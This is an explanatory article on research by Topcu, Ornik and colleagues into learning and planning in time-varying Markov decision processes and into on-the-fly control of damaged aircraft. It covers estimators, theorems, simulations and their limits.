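# Ufuk Topcu's work on time-varying Markov decision processes and adapting to unforeseen changes

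## What problem does this work address, and why does ordinary learning fail at it?

Ufuk Topcu is a professor of aerospace engineering at the University of Texas at Austin. He studies how to design autonomous systems, such as unmanned aircraft and planetary rovers, and verify that they will behave as intended. Part of his research concerns machines whose surroundings or own behaviour change during operation in ways nobody programmed them to handle. Two papers are central to this research. *Control-Oriented Learning on the Fly* (Ornik, Israel and Topcu, 2017) is about how to steer a physical system whose behaviour has just become almost entirely unknown, such as an aircraft after a collision. *Learning and Planning for Time-Varying MDPs Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Ornik and Topcu, 2021) deals mainly with slower change, in which an agent has to keep updating its model of the environment.

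Melkior Ornik, the first author of both papers, worked in Austin when the earlier one appeared. He is now an associate professor, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's profile *Melkior Ornik* lists the control of systems in uncertain or changing environments among his interests. Arie Israel is a mathematician at Austin who studies how much one can deduce from very little data.

### Two models of a system

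The 2021 paper uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of an agent that moves between states by taking actions. For a cleaning robot in a flat, the states could be the rooms and the actions the doors it can head for. If the robot heads from the hall to the kitchen, it might get there with probability 0.9 and get stuck on the edge of the hall carpet with probability 0.1. These are transition probabilities. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and for any given s and a these probabilities sum to 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, based either on the present state alone or on the time and the past as well. A reward function scores each action in each state, and the usual aim is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Finding such a policy is routine when the transition probabilities are known and the MDP doesn't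 change.

A time-varying MDP adds the time step t to the transition probability, so P(s, a, s′, t) may differ from one step to the next. For example, a transition probability may fall from 0.9 to 0.6 as a carpet edge frays and a robot's wheels wear down.

An aircraft does not hop between rooms, so the 2017 paper describes its dynamics in continuous time. Dynamics here means the rule by which a system's state changes, given its present state and the control applied:

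ẋ = f(x) + g₁(x)u₁ + … + gₘ(x)uₘ

For a car, the state x holds its position, heading and speed, and ẋ is the rate at which these change. The controls u₁ and u₂ are the steering wheel and the pedal, each scaled from −1 to 1. The function f(x) gives the car's motion with both controls at zero, and each gᵢ(x) gives the effect of one control in that state. This effect can vary a lot between states. The same small turn of the wheel changes the car's heading faster at motorway speed than at walking pace. The formula makes each control's effect proportional to the size of the control. Ornik and colleagues call this a technical assumption, and it holds for standard linear aircraft models and common models of quadrotor helicopters.

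### A change during the only run

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was learned and those in which it is used. The usual remedy is to gather data under the new conditions, retrain the model and redeploy it. Neither paper's setting allows this, because the change comes during operation and the agent has a single run in which to learn about it and act on it. In the 2017 paper, the functions f and g are unknown when the run begins, and the run starts from one state and cannot be repeated. Ornik and Topcu also rule out learning from repeated runs.

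The 2017 paper is motivated by a real accident in which an aircraft lost a wing after colliding with another. The pilot kept enough control to land at a nearby airbase, relying on intuition and on experience of flying that aircraft. Ornik and colleagues want a methodical substitute for that intuition. The data-driven methods available to them needed either a lot of data or some prior knowledge of the dynamics, and neither is available after an aircraft loses a wing. The theory of control under disturbances does not help either, because the general dynamics are also unknown at that point. It normally assumes they are known and protects the system against bounded departures from them.

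The 2017 paper addresses sudden change. Its problem begins at the moment of failure, so the controller uses no earlier data and faces a rule that is unknown but fixed from then on.

A rover on another planet faces gradual change. Engineers can predict how the temperature will vary over the day and the season, but mostly not how wind will reshape the terrain. After an abrupt change, an agent is better off dropping its old data because they are mostly misleading. When conditions drift, however, this morning's data are still roughly right, and an agent that discards them has very little left to learn from.

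### Why counting fails

The classical way to learn a transition probability is to take the share of all past tries that had a given outcome. If the robot has headed for the kitchen 50 times and arrived 45 times, the estimate is 0.9. When the true probabilities never change, the law of large numbers guarantees that the estimates converge to them, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

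Suppose a rover has tried one action 100 times and moved north every time. Then something breaks, and the same action always moves it south. After 100 more tries, the count-based estimate of the probability of moving south is only 0.5, though the true probability is now 1. The estimate reaches 0.75 at 300 tries after the change, comes within 0.1 of the truth at 900, and comes within 0.01 at 9,900. In general, Ornik and Topcu point out that an action with v earlier tries can need up to v(1 − η)/η more before the error falls to η, and the error may never reach zero.

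Past experience makes this worse. A rover with 1,000 old tries would need 9,000 new ones to reach the same accuracy of 0.1. Only tries of the same action in the same state count, so this may take much longer than 9,000 time steps.

When transition probabilities keep drifting, estimates from counting past transitions do not converge to the current values. Ornik and Topcu simulated a system with two states in which the probability of switching from one to the other rises and falls periodically, by no more than about 0.005 per step. The estimate from counting approached the long-run average of one half, which is a poor estimate of the probability at almost any given moment, and its mean error was 0.28.

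### Restarting and sliding windows

An agent that starts learning afresh whenever its environment changes will never finish if the environment changes all the time. It could restart only after a large enough change or a long enough interval, but someone would have to choose that threshold, balancing the time relearning takes away from the task against long stretches of working from an outdated model.

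For agents that restart on a schedule, theorists have bounded the regret, which is the reward lost compared with an agent that knew the environment. Over T steps, the bound grows roughly as V^(1/3) · T^(2/3), where V is the total change in the environment over the run. If V is fixed, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. But the schedule depends on V, so the designer must know or guess it beforehand. If the environment drifts at a constant pace, V grows in proportion to T, so the bound grows as fast as T and doesn't guarantee that the loss per step will shrink.

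A sliding window is a smoother version of the same fix, in which the agent counts only its most recent tries. It works well for the rover whose action flipped from north to south, because the estimate is exactly right once the old tries have left the window. Ornik and Topcu concede this and add that a window of any finite length would work in that special case.

Ordinary learning has more trouble with drift. Suppose the probability of an action's outcome is near one half and rises by 0.001 per step, and the agent tries the action at every step. Averaging over more steps reduces the chance error of a small sample, but it also makes the estimate lag further behind the true probability.

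| Tries in the window | Typical chance error | Lag behind the present value |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.20 |

A window of about 100 tries is reasonable here only because the rate of drift is given. If the drift were ten times faster, the estimate would lag by about half the whole range of probabilities. The same would happen if the drift stayed slow but the agent took the action only once in ten steps, since 100 tries would then span 1,000 steps. Whoever sets the window length assumes something about how fast the world changes and how often the agent will take the action, usually without writing it down. In the two-state simulation, a window cut the mean error of counting from 0.28 to 0.14, but the estimate still lagged because the true value changed before the agent had collected enough samples of it.

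Making time part of the state does not help the agent learn. "In the hall at step 7" and "in the hall at step 8" become different states, and the time-varying MDP becomes an ordinary one with infinitely many states and fixed probabilities. The standard theory of planning then applies, but it gives a best policy only if the probabilities are already known. The agent cannot estimate them by repeating an experiment, because it visits each state at most once.

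### Why some limit on change is necessary

All these repairs have to assume that recent data are a better guide to the present than old data. If the transition probabilities at different times were unrelated, even a perfect record of the past would be useless, and Ornik and Topcu call any attempt at learning in that case meaningless. A robot with 25 possible positions and 4 actions in each, for example, would have 100 combinations of position and action to learn about, but it could try only one of them before all the probabilities changed again.

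The same problem arises if we look for the probabilities that best explain the observations. If those probabilities can change without limit, the best explanation is always that each observed outcome was certain when it happened. This fits the observations perfectly but implies nothing about the next step.

The 2021 paper therefore assumes a rate bound, ε, the most that any transition probability can change in one time step:

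|P(s, a, s′, t + 1) − P(s, a, s′, t)| ≤ ε

Even this bound helps only a little. Let ε be 0.01, and suppose the agent knows that a probability is exactly 0.5. One step later, the true value lies between 0.49 and 0.51. After ten steps without another observation, it lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and after fifty it could be anything from 0 to 1. Old knowledge goes out of date at a rate set by ε, so the agent has to keep observing. Since perfect knowledge is out of reach, the paper's goal is to keep the uncertainty as low as possible. Its estimator, the change-conscious maximum likelihood estimate (CCMLE), is the sequence of transition probabilities that makes the observations most likely while respecting the bound.

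Ornik and Topcu suggest that a designer could get the bound ε from earlier study of whatever drives the change, such as wind or temperature. This seems plausible for a rover on terrain that scientists have watched for years, but much less so for a machine sent somewhere new. If an aircraft lost a wing, the change would exceed any bound small enough to be useful.

For that case, the 2017 paper instead assumes a limit on how fast the functions f and g vary between states: the values of each function at two states a distance d apart differ by at most a constant times d. What the controller learned a few metres back is therefore still nearly right. Conditions far ahead remain unknown until the aircraft gets there, so Ornik and colleagues doubt that any method could find the best route to the runway under their two requirements. They settle for myopic control, which means choosing at each moment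 the control that makes the present direction of motion look best.

### The Air Force project

Both kinds of limit are side information, meaning what is known about a system before any data are collected. In 2018 this idea became the basis of a larger project led by Topcu and sponsored by the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR). The Department of Defense's *MURI 2018 Awards Announcement* (2018) lists the project under the topic "Physically Viable Learning for Control of Autonomous Dynamical Systems", with the University of Texas at Austin, Princeton and Northeastern as members. The award was worth $7.5 million, and the team included Israel and the Princeton mathematician Charles Fefferman.

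The project summary, AFOSR's *Verifiable, Control-Oriented Learning On The Fly*, promises algorithms that adapt to unforeseen and possibly abrupt changes, that come with verifiable guarantees of safety and performance, and that both obey and exploit the laws of physics. It divides the work into three thrusts:

- **Learning** combines side information with data from the run to bound how wrong the learned model can be, whether the unknown part is a handful of numbers or a whole function.
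- **Verification** uses the learned models to determine whether a control strategy keeps viable operation possible, for instance by making progress on the mission without endangering later safety, and to estimate how likely failure is.
- **Joint learning and control** looks for strategies that balance learning the dynamics against keeping the likelihood of mission failure low.

The summary also describes a plan to quantify the trade-off between the strength of a guarantee, the data and side information it requires, and the computation involved. Roughly, a designer with little data must either know more in advance or accept a weaker guarantee. Computation matters because a falling aircraft needs a response quickly. Israel said his own earlier algorithms "take a long time to process data" in the Cockrell School of Engineering's *Creating Truly Autonomous Systems is the Goal of New $7.5 Million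 Engineering Project* (2018).

The most unusual stated goal is that a system should "survive disruptions or recognize its impossibility". If an aircraft cannot reach any runway, recognizing this early leaves some choice of where to come down. Recognizing impossibility is also harder to promise than good performance, because it requires a proof that no available control would work when the controller has only begun to learn the dynamics. The work had a military purpose, which the University of Texas at Austin's *Ufuk Topcu Leads $7.5 Million Project to Create Truly Autonomous Systems* (2018) gives as reducing the number of unmanned aircraft lost in combat to unforeseen failures or damage.

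Topcu had made the general case a year earlier, in the University of Texas at Austin's *Robot Control* (2017): "We can't pre-program everything about an autonomous vehicle". At the launch of the project he said that its algorithms would "obey and leverage the laws of physics and contextual knowledge". In the abstract of his *Plenary talk 1 for DCL Student Symposium 2022*, he reported that building physical, contextual or structural knowledge into learning improved data efficiency "by several orders of magnitude" and helped systems generalise better to environments and tasks they had not met before. His examples are neural networks with physics built in and a method that infers a task while learning to carry it out. The abstract gives no figures to check, and coping with a new environment is easier than coping with one that changes halfway through the only run. Topcu is still cautious about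 the harder problem. He and Thorpe write in *From adaptation to estimation*, the abstract of a 2026 talk, that adapting as fast as a controller has to act, while staying safe, "remains difficult for existing methods".

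## How can an agent learn and plan in an environment that keeps changing?

The change-conscious maximum likelihood estimate (CCMLE) adapts the maximum likelihood estimate, a standard tool in statistics. A model's likelihood is the probability the observed data would have if the model were true, and the maximum likelihood estimate is the model with the highest likelihood. Ornik and Topcu estimate a whole history of transition probabilities this way, with a separate set for every past time step.

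### The estimator

Suppose the agent was in state sₜ at step t, took action aₜ and arrived in state sₜ₊₁. The CCMLE is the set of values P̃(s, a, s′, t) that maximises the product, over all past steps t, of

P̃(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁, t)

subject to these conditions for every state, action and time:

- P̃(s, a, s′, t) ≥ 0
- the values of P̃(s, a, s′, t) over all next states s′ sum to 1
- |P̃(s, a, s′, t + 1) − P̃(s, a, s′, t)| ≤ ε

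The rate bound ε may also differ from step to step if the designer knows that the environment changes faster at some times than at others.

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without changing where the maximum occurs. The negative of that sum is convex and all the conditions are linear, so minimizing it is a convex problem. Any local optimum is therefore also a global one, and standard software can solve the problem.

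The problem keeps growing because every time step adds a new copy of all the transition probabilities. A robot with 25 positions and 4 actions has 25 × 4 × 25 = 2,500 of them, which makes 2.5 million unknowns after 1,000 steps. The problem splits into separate parts, one for each combination of state and action, but each part also grows and has 25,000 unknowns by then.

Ornik and Topcu therefore also use a "forgetful" version, which drops observations more than 1/ε steps old. In that time a probability could have moved from 0 to 1. With ε at 0.01, this version keeps 100 steps, and each part of the robot's problem stops growing at 2,500 unknowns. The cutoff is a heuristic, because old observations can still affect the present estimate through the steps in between, and nobody has bounded the error from dropping them.

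### A worked example

Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, A and B, and an agent tries it at three successive steps and gets B, B, A. What was the chance of A on the third try?

Let x be that chance and let ε be 0.2. The data are most likely if A was improbable during the first two tries and probable at the third, so the best history has the chance of A climbing as fast as the bound allows, from x − 0.4 to x − 0.2 to x. The chances of B at the first two tries are then 1.4 − x and 1.2 − x, and the likelihood of the data is

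L(x) = x(1.2 − x)(1.4 − x) = x³ − 2.6x² + 1.68x

This is highest where its slope is zero, so 3x² − 5.2x + 1.68 = 0, which gives x ≈ 0.43. (The other root is above 1 and cannot be a probability.) The same reasoning for other values of ε gives these estimates:

| ε | Chance of A at try 1 | At try 2 | At try 3 | Likelihood of B, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
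| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the true chance of A was one third all along, the sequence B, B, A is unsurprising, but an agent with a loose bound mistakes it for a change in the environment. If the environment really has changed, an agent whose bound is too tight attributes the change in its observations to chance.

The last column shows why the agent cannot choose ε by looking for the best fit: a looser bound never fits the data worse.

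### What the theorems guarantee

When ε is 0, the agent is certain that nothing changes, and the CCMLE equals the classical estimate, which is the share of past tries that had the outcome (Proposition 3).

Theorem 4 covers an environment that changes for a while and then settles, provided the agent knows a time by which it will have settled. If the agent keeps trying an action, its estimate converges to the true probability with probability 1. Counting also converges in that case, so the CCMLE has no advantage in the long run.

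Theorem 5 shows the advantage in a case where, from step N onwards, an action in a given state always has the same outcome. If the agent tries the action even once at least 1/ε steps after N, the CCMLE estimate of that outcome's current probability is exactly 1. The agent doesn't need to know that the change has stopped. With ε at 0.01 the wait is 100 steps, whereas the rover in the earlier example needed 9,900 tries to come within 0.01 of the true probability by counting.

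The proof takes the history that best fitted the earlier data and sets the newest probability as far above the previous one as the bound permits. Any history with a lower newest probability must fit worse than this one. So each new sighting of the outcome raises the estimate by at least ε for every step since the last try, until the estimate reaches 1.

The property that makes the CCMLE exact when an outcome is certain can also make it badly wrong when the outcome is random. If the true chance of A is one half, five successive steps all give A with probability 1 in 32, and with ε at 0.2 that is enough to push the estimate to 1.

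### Uncertainty and the exploration bonus

An agent has to know which of its estimates are uncertain to decide what to try next. Ornik and Topcu measure the uncertainty U of an action in a given state as the larger of two distances. The first is how far one more observation could move the estimate. The second is how far apart two estimates can be when they are equally likely given the data.

Different estimates can be equally likely because the data determine only the probabilities of outcomes that the agent saw, at the times it saw them. The other probabilities can take any values that satisfy the constraints. These values form a polytope, a flat-sided shape in many dimensions, and the agent can find the largest distances between estimates by comparing the polytope's corners.

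In the example with ε at 0.2, the chance of A is 0.43 at the third try, so at the fourth step it could be anything from 0.23 to 0.63. If the agent tried the action again, its estimate for that step would become 0.80 if it saw A and 0.20 if it saw B. The widest gap is 0.57, between 0.23 and 0.80. The chance of B shifts by the same amount, so the distance in both dimensions is 0.57 × √2, and U is about 0.81. U can be at most √2, about 1.41. An agent with the same data and an ε of 0 would have a U of 0.24.

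Theorem 10 concerns the case in which nothing changes. After k tries of an action, in an MDP with n states,

√(1 − 1/n) / (1 + k) ≤ U ≤ √2 / (1 + k)

The uncertainty U therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/(1 + k), like the exploration bonus that Kolter and Ng proposed in 2009 for unchanging MDPs. But when ε is above 0, U grows again while the agent doesn't take the action.

The planning rule adds this uncertainty to the reward. At each step, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total of

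R(s, a) + β · U(s, a)

over the coming steps, where R is the known reward and β sets how much reward a unit of uncertainty is worth. It calculates the expectation as if its current estimates were correct, takes one action, and then estimates and plans again. An agent with β at 0 never goes out of its way to learn, and one with a huge β does nothing else.

Predicting future uncertainty takes a lot of computation and gets less reliable the further ahead the agent looks. In their simulations, Ornik and Topcu either set β to 0 or let the agent look only one step beyond its current action, so they did not test the bonus with long-range planning.

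### Experiments in which the bound held

In the patrol experiment, an agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid whose outer squares were walls. At first its four movement actions took it north, east, south and west. Over 100 steps, the effects of the north and south actions gradually swapped, as did those of east and west, at exactly the assumed rate of 0.01 per step. In a run devoted to learning, the agent always took its least-used action. The mean error was 0.03 with the CCMLE and 0.11 with counting. The CCMLE estimated the new probabilities exactly by about step 120, although Theorem 5 guaranteed this only by step 200.

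In a separate run, the agent had to visit the east, south, west and north walls repeatedly in that order. Planning with β set to 0, it reached 38 walls in 200 steps using the CCMLE and 18 using counting.

Two features made this task easier. The outcomes ended up certain, which is the case Theorem 5 covers, and the agent knew that its actions worked the same way on every inner square. Without that knowledge, it would have had to learn the effects of five actions, including staying put, separately on each of nine squares. It could have tried each of these 45 combinations only about twice while the change was under way.

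The periodic two-state task described earlier is a harder test because the outcomes stay random. The mean error was 0.06 for the CCMLE, 0.05 for its forgetful version, 0.14 for a sliding window and 0.28 for counting, so forgetting did not make the CCMLE less accurate here. The comparison with the window is less conclusive. Ornik and Topcu suggest a memory of 1/ε, about 200 steps here, for both the forgetful CCMLE and the window. A shorter window would have lagged less and might well have done better.

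They then turned this into a planning problem. In the first state, the agent could take a safe action, which gave a reward of 1 and kept it there, or a risky action, which gave no immediate reward but had a chance of moving it to the second state. The only action in the second state gave a reward of 3 and returned the agent to the first. The agent took the risky action when it estimated the chance of success to be above two thirds, because 3 times that chance is then more than the reward of 2 from two safe actions.

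Without a bonus, even an agent with the CCMLE soon stopped gambling for good. Once its estimate fell below two thirds, it played safe and no longer observed the gamble's outcomes. Its estimate therefore stayed low while the true chance rose again, and its average reward settled at 1. A counting agent also ends up always playing safe, even with a conventional bonus, because that bonus shrinks with the number of tries while the estimate approaches one half.

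With β at 3/√2, the agent's average reward was about 1.15. An agent that always knew the true chance of success and gambled whenever it was above two thirds would have averaged about 1.2. In this problem U is √2 times the uncertainty in the chance of success, so the bonus was 3 times that uncertainty. The reward for success is also 3, so the agent in effect added its uncertainty to its estimated chance of success. It returned to the gamble after long enough away, and kept gambling if the odds had improved. A much larger β made it gamble all the time, and its average reward was only 0.88, less than if it had never explored.

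In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses among several levers with unknown payouts. In an example with five levers, one always paid 1. Each of the other four paid either nothing or between 2 and 5, and its expected payout varied between 0 and 1.9 at its own rate. Each of these four averaged 0.95 over time, so a counting agent would eventually pull only the lever that always paid 1. An agent with the forgetful CCMLE and a bonus earned 25% more over 10,000 steps.

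Ornik and Topcu deliberately set ε to 0.25, at least 2.5 times the fastest real change on any lever, and took β from an earlier version of the experiment "almost accidentally". The result is encouraging for designers who know only a rough bound on the rate of change. But a bandit is an easy test, because a bad pull wastes one step and leaves the agent in no worse a position for the next. The comparison also changed both the estimator and the bonus, so their separate contributions are unknown.

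The last simulation involved only estimation. A balloon drifted over a grid while the wind turned by 2 to 4 degrees per step, partly at random. With a correct bound of 0.05, the CCMLE's error in the worst-estimated probability averaged 0.21, which was still large but about half the 0.4 from counting.

### Noisy sensors and limited computing

The methods so far assume that the agent can see which state it is in. In *Weathering Ongoing Uncertainty*, Puthumanaillam, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to agents with noisy sensors. They kept a bound on the rate of change and gave more weight to observations that are recent, unusual or made under conditions like the present ones. In a strengthening current, their simulated boat followed 117 of 150 waypoints, against 103 for the best alternative. In steady conditions it followed 121, against 129 for a standard planner. They gave no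 theorems. Puthumanaillam, Mamik and Ornik later applied the method in a NASA aircraft simulator in *Online Learning and Planning in Time-Varying Environments*.

A small robot may also lack the power to estimate and plan again at every step. In *When Should a Robot Replan?*, Musavi, Puthumanaillam and colleagues (2026) gave the robot a fixed number of updates and a rule for when to use them. The robot updates when a score based on the accumulated change and the time remaining crosses a threshold, or when it would otherwise fall behind in using its updates. They flew a small quadrotor through 15 layouts of dense obstacles with six updates in 60 steps. It reached the goal in 73% of the layouts, compared with 53% with evenly spaced updates and 67% with a simpler rule based only on accumulated change, a difference of one layout between the two adaptive rules. In the main simulations, the robot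 received the true transition probabilities at each update, so those results measure the effect of update timing but not the quality of the estimates.

### What is not proved

Ornik and Topcu prove that the CCMLE is correct in an environment that never settles, but their proof covers only outcomes that become certain. They have no bound on its error when outcomes stay random, as in the two-state, bandit and wind examples. The low errors in those examples come from particular simulations, and a designer cannot calculate in advance how large the error might be on a new problem.

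There is also no proof that the planning rule is optimal or nearly optimal. Kolter and Ng could show that, with high probability, their bonus leads to a policy that is nearly optimal in their Bayesian sense. Their result depends on the agent eventually knowing enough about the MDP, which never happens if the MDP keeps changing. Ornik and Topcu have no such guarantee for their own bonus, even when the environment does not change.

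They also leave open how to choose β, and the two-state task shows that a poorly chosen β can be worse than no bonus. The question remained open in 2026. Musavi and Ornik (2026), in *Dynamic Regret in Time-varying MDPs with Intermittent Information*, kept the bonus and bounded the reward that the agent loses, but β enters their bound only as an additional loss. Because the bound does not account for how exploration improves later estimates, it cannot be used to determine how much exploration is worthwhile. In the later scheduling paper, Musavi and colleagues planned without a bonus.

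## How can a controller learn a damaged system's behaviour during a single run?

The pilot who landed after losing a wing had to learn what his controls now did while using them to stay in the air. Ornik and colleagues automate what a driver might do in an unfamiliar vehicle, which is to move the controls a little and see how the vehicle responds before trying anything larger. They call these small movements wiggles.

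The controller is not given the function f, which describes how the system moves when all controls are zero, or the functions gᵢ, which describe the effect of each control. It may be given limits on how large these functions are and how fast they vary between states, and it observes the state exactly.

The task is a reach-avoid problem, in which the aircraft must reach a target, such as a runway, as soon as possible without entering a forbidden region, such as the ground. The controller cannot compare whole routes through states the aircraft has not visited, so myopic control compares only the directions in which the aircraft could move from its current state. The controller has to estimate even these directions, because it has data on the effects of only a few control settings at any state.

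### Scoring the present direction

The designer supplies a goodness function G, which scores a velocity given the trajectory so far. Choosing G is a matter of judgement, even for a task as simple as keeping a gliding aircraft off the ground. Suppose one control setting moves the aircraft 100 metres forward and 5 metres down each second, and another moves it 50 forward and 4 down. From a height of 100 metres, the first gives 20 seconds in the air and 2,000 metres of travel, while the second gives 25 seconds and 1,250 metres. The first scores higher if G measures the slope of the path, and the second if it measures vertical speed. Ornik and colleagues regard both choices of G as reasonable.

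A sensible G can still lead a system into a forbidden region. In their example, the system can move only along a certain curve, but the designer does not know this. At the present point, one direction along the curve leads away from the forbidden region faster than the other, so it scores higher under G. Further on, the curve bends back and enters the region. A designer who knew the curve's shape could have built this side information into G, and the other direction would then have scored higher.

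### The algorithm

Each cycle has five steps, and u* starts at zero:

1. Apply the current best control setting, u*, for a short time τ.
2. Change one of the m controls by a small amount δ, hold that setting for τ, and do the same for each of the other controls in turn.
3. Divide each of the m + 1 displacements by τ to estimate the velocity that each setting produces.
4. Combine these estimates to predict the velocity for every possible setting.
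5. Make the setting with the highest predicted goodness the new u*, and start again.

Step 4 works because each control's effect is proportional to its size, so m + 1 measurements determine the effect of all settings. The aircraft can keep steering while it learns because every setting it tests is close to the best one it knows.

Suppose an aircraft has one working control, which acts directly on its vertical speed and ranges from −1 to 1. The current setting is 0.2, τ is 0.1 seconds and δ is 0.1. Over a period of τ, the aircraft sinks 50 centimetres at a setting of 0.2 and 48 centimetres at 0.3. The estimated velocities are therefore −5.0 and −4.8 metres per second, so raising the setting by a full unit adds 2 metres per second. The controller predicts a velocity of −3.4 metres per second at a setting of 1 and −7.4 at a setting of −1. If G is vertical speed, the controller chooses a setting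 of 1.

### How close to the best direction?

Theorem 18 concerns the gap between the goodness of the direction in which the system is moving and that of the best direction available to it at that moment. From the end of the first cycle onwards, this gap is at most

6L(M₀ + 1)(M₁ + 1)(m + 1)³(1 + 4m√m/δ)τ + LM₀(m + 1)δ

Here m is the number of controls, δ the size of a wiggle and τ its duration. The other constants are limits that the designer must know:

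- M₀ is the largest size that f or any gᵢ can have.
- M₁ is the most that any of them can change per unit of distance between states.
- L limits, in the same way, how fast G varies with the trajectory and the velocity.

The first term comes from errors in the estimated velocities. The system keeps moving during a cycle, so the controller measures each velocity at a slightly different state, which causes an error proportional to τ. The controller then multiplies this error when it extrapolates from a small change in control to a large one. In the example, it multiplied the difference it measured for a 0.1 change in control by 8 to predict the effect of the full setting. A smaller δ would have required more extrapolation. The second term comes from the wiggling itself, since a control that is off by δ moves the system in a slightly worse direction.

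The first term therefore grows roughly with τ/δ and the second with δ, so both are small only if τ is far smaller than δ. To halve the bound, a designer has to halve δ and cut τ to a quarter. The first term also grows with the number of controls, and going from one control to four makes it about 125 times larger.

Even a gap of zero would not make the system safe. In the curve example, a controller that always found the best-looking direction would steer straight into the forbidden region.

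### Two simulations outside the guarantee

Ornik and colleagues tested the algorithm on a Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system with two state variables, x₁ and x₂. The single control could range from −2 to 2, and the task was to bring x₂ from −2 to 0 and keep it there. They set G to −v₂ arctan(x₂), where v₂ is the rate of change of x₂, so that G is positive whenever x₂ is moving towards 0. With τ = 10⁻⁴ and δ = 10⁻³, x₂ reached 0 and then stayed within 0.005 of it.

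The theorem did not guarantee this. If x₁ and x₂ stay between −5 and 5, then M₀ is 250, M₁ is 99 and L is 29. The bound at the simulated values is then about 1.4 × 10⁷. The best attainable goodness at the start was about 1.1, so the bound was too loose to rule out moving x₂ the wrong way.

Ornik and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing initial progress would require a τ below 10⁻⁷ and a δ below 10⁻⁴. These conditions are necessary but far from sufficient, because at those values the bound is still about 140,000. Bringing it below 1.1 takes a δ of about 4 × 10⁻⁵ and a τ of about 10⁻¹³, which is too small for any actuator. The bound is loose partly because M₀ and M₁ are worst-case values over the whole square.

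For the damaged aircraft, they took a linear model of a Boeing 747 in landing configuration and added terms that make its pitch rate erratic, as damage to the horizontal stabiliser might. They concede that the model may not match any real kind of damage. The aircraft began in level flight at 100 feet. In order of priority, the controller had to keep it off the ground, avoid steep pitch angles and climb rates above 30 feet per second, and settle it between 900 and 1,100 feet.

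When the aircraft needed to climb, G rewarded an increasing pitch rate and a decreasing downward speed. Scoring the climb rate would have been useless, because in this model every control setting gives the same climb rate at any given instant. The elevator and engines act on the pitch rate and the vertical speed, and the altitude responds only afterwards. The designers needed some knowledge of how aircraft fly to write this function, but they used no numbers from the model.

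The aircraft climbed to about 1,000 feet in 75 seconds, needed about another 75 seconds before it stayed within the desired band, and settled near 960 feet. Its pitch angle and climb rate occasionally left their desired ranges. Nobody had chosen 960 feet as the target. Once the aircraft was flying almost level within the band, G was 0 for every setting, so the controller left both controls at zero and the aircraft reached its natural equilibrium.

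Theorem 18 does not apply to this run because no constant L exists when G switches abruptly between rules, as it did when the aircraft passed 100 feet. Ornik and colleagues also changed the algorithm to save computation, so that in each 0.1-second cycle it tested the controls for 10⁻⁴ seconds and held the chosen setting for the rest.

### Wind and faulty sensors

The algorithm handles wind because it does not need to identify the cause of the aircraft's motion. A gust changes the displacements, and the controller learns its effect together with the other influences on the aircraft's motion. The theorem covers such disturbances and dynamics that change over time, provided that both vary at a limited rate. With these variations, the constants M₀ and M₁ are larger, so the designer needs a smaller τ and δ for the same guarantee.

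Sensor error is more dangerous because it changes the measured displacements without any real motion. In the example with one control, suppose the altimeter reading taken between the two tests is 2 centimetres too high. The aircraft then seems to sink 48 centimetres at the first setting and 50 at the second, so the control appears to work backwards. The controller therefore chooses −1, and the aircraft sinks at 7.4 metres per second instead of the achievable 3.4.

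A shorter τ makes this worse. If τ were 0.01 seconds, the displacements would be a tenth as large and an error of 2 millimetres would be enough to reverse the controller's choice. The theorem gives a better guarantee when τ is very small, but it assumes perfect observation, so a designer with real sensors cannot rely on it alone to choose τ.

### Enclosing every possible behaviour

Myopic control estimates the dynamics from the latest cycle alone. Later work makes more use of earlier data and side information, and combining the two was one aim of the 2018 Air Force project. *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Systems* (Djeumou, Vinod and colleagues, 2020) presents two algorithms that combine them. DaTaReach computes a region that must contain the system's next states, and DaTaControl uses that region to choose a control.

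DaTaReach begins with a range of possible values for f and each gᵢ at every state where it has data. It then extends these ranges to other states using known limits on how fast the functions vary. Suppose the data show that f is between 2.0 and 2.2 at a speed of 10, and between 2.3 and 2.5 at a speed of 13, and suppose that f changes by at most 0.1 per unit of speed. At a speed of 12, f must then be between 1.8 and 2.4 based on the first measurement and between 2.2 and 2.6 based on the second, so it is between 2.2 and 2.4.

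With such a range for every function, DaTaReach encloses all dynamics consistent with the data and the limits. It then calculates a box that contains every state these dynamics could produce after a short time step. If the assumptions hold, this box contains the system's reachable set, though it may be much larger than necessary. The method also allows for sensor error if the designer knows the largest possible error in the measured state and in its measured rate of change.

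Further side information shrinks the box by ruling out some of the dynamics that the data alone would permit. For example, the designer may know that one quantity always increases with another, that a vehicle's position has no effect on how it turns, or that the pitch angle changes at exactly the pitch rate.

The guarantee depends on the limits being right. In the example, if f could change by 0.4 per unit of speed, its value at a speed of 12 could be as high as 2.9, well outside the calculated range. The controller would detect the mistake only if no value satisfied two of its measurements at once. A limit that is too loose is safer because the box still contains the true value, but the box may be too wide to be useful. Djeumou and colleagues note that one can estimate the limits from data, but that this weakens the guarantees.

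DaTaControl looks one step ahead and scores the next state with a cost function. Because it does not know the next state, it assumes either the most favourable state in the enclosure or one particular prediction from inside it. For quadratic costs, Djeumou and colleagues prove that the gap between the calculated cost and the true best one-step cost shrinks with the width of the enclosure. They mention, but do not develop, a cautious version that would prepare for the worst state in the enclosure. DaTaControl therefore does not automatically ensure that all the states within DaTaReach's bounds are safe.

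Djeumou and colleagues simulated three systems: a unicycle driving to a target, the damaged 747 from the 2017 paper holding a pitch angle, and a quadrotor reaching a set height and horizontal speed. The aircraft and quadrotor runs began with ten measurements taken over about a tenth of a second. DaTaControl was between 100 and 100,000 times faster than the other methods and more accurate in most of the tests. With noisy measurements of the nonlinear 747, two of the other methods failed altogether. Djeumou and colleagues also state that myopic control needs significantly more data than their method, but they did not include it in the comparison.

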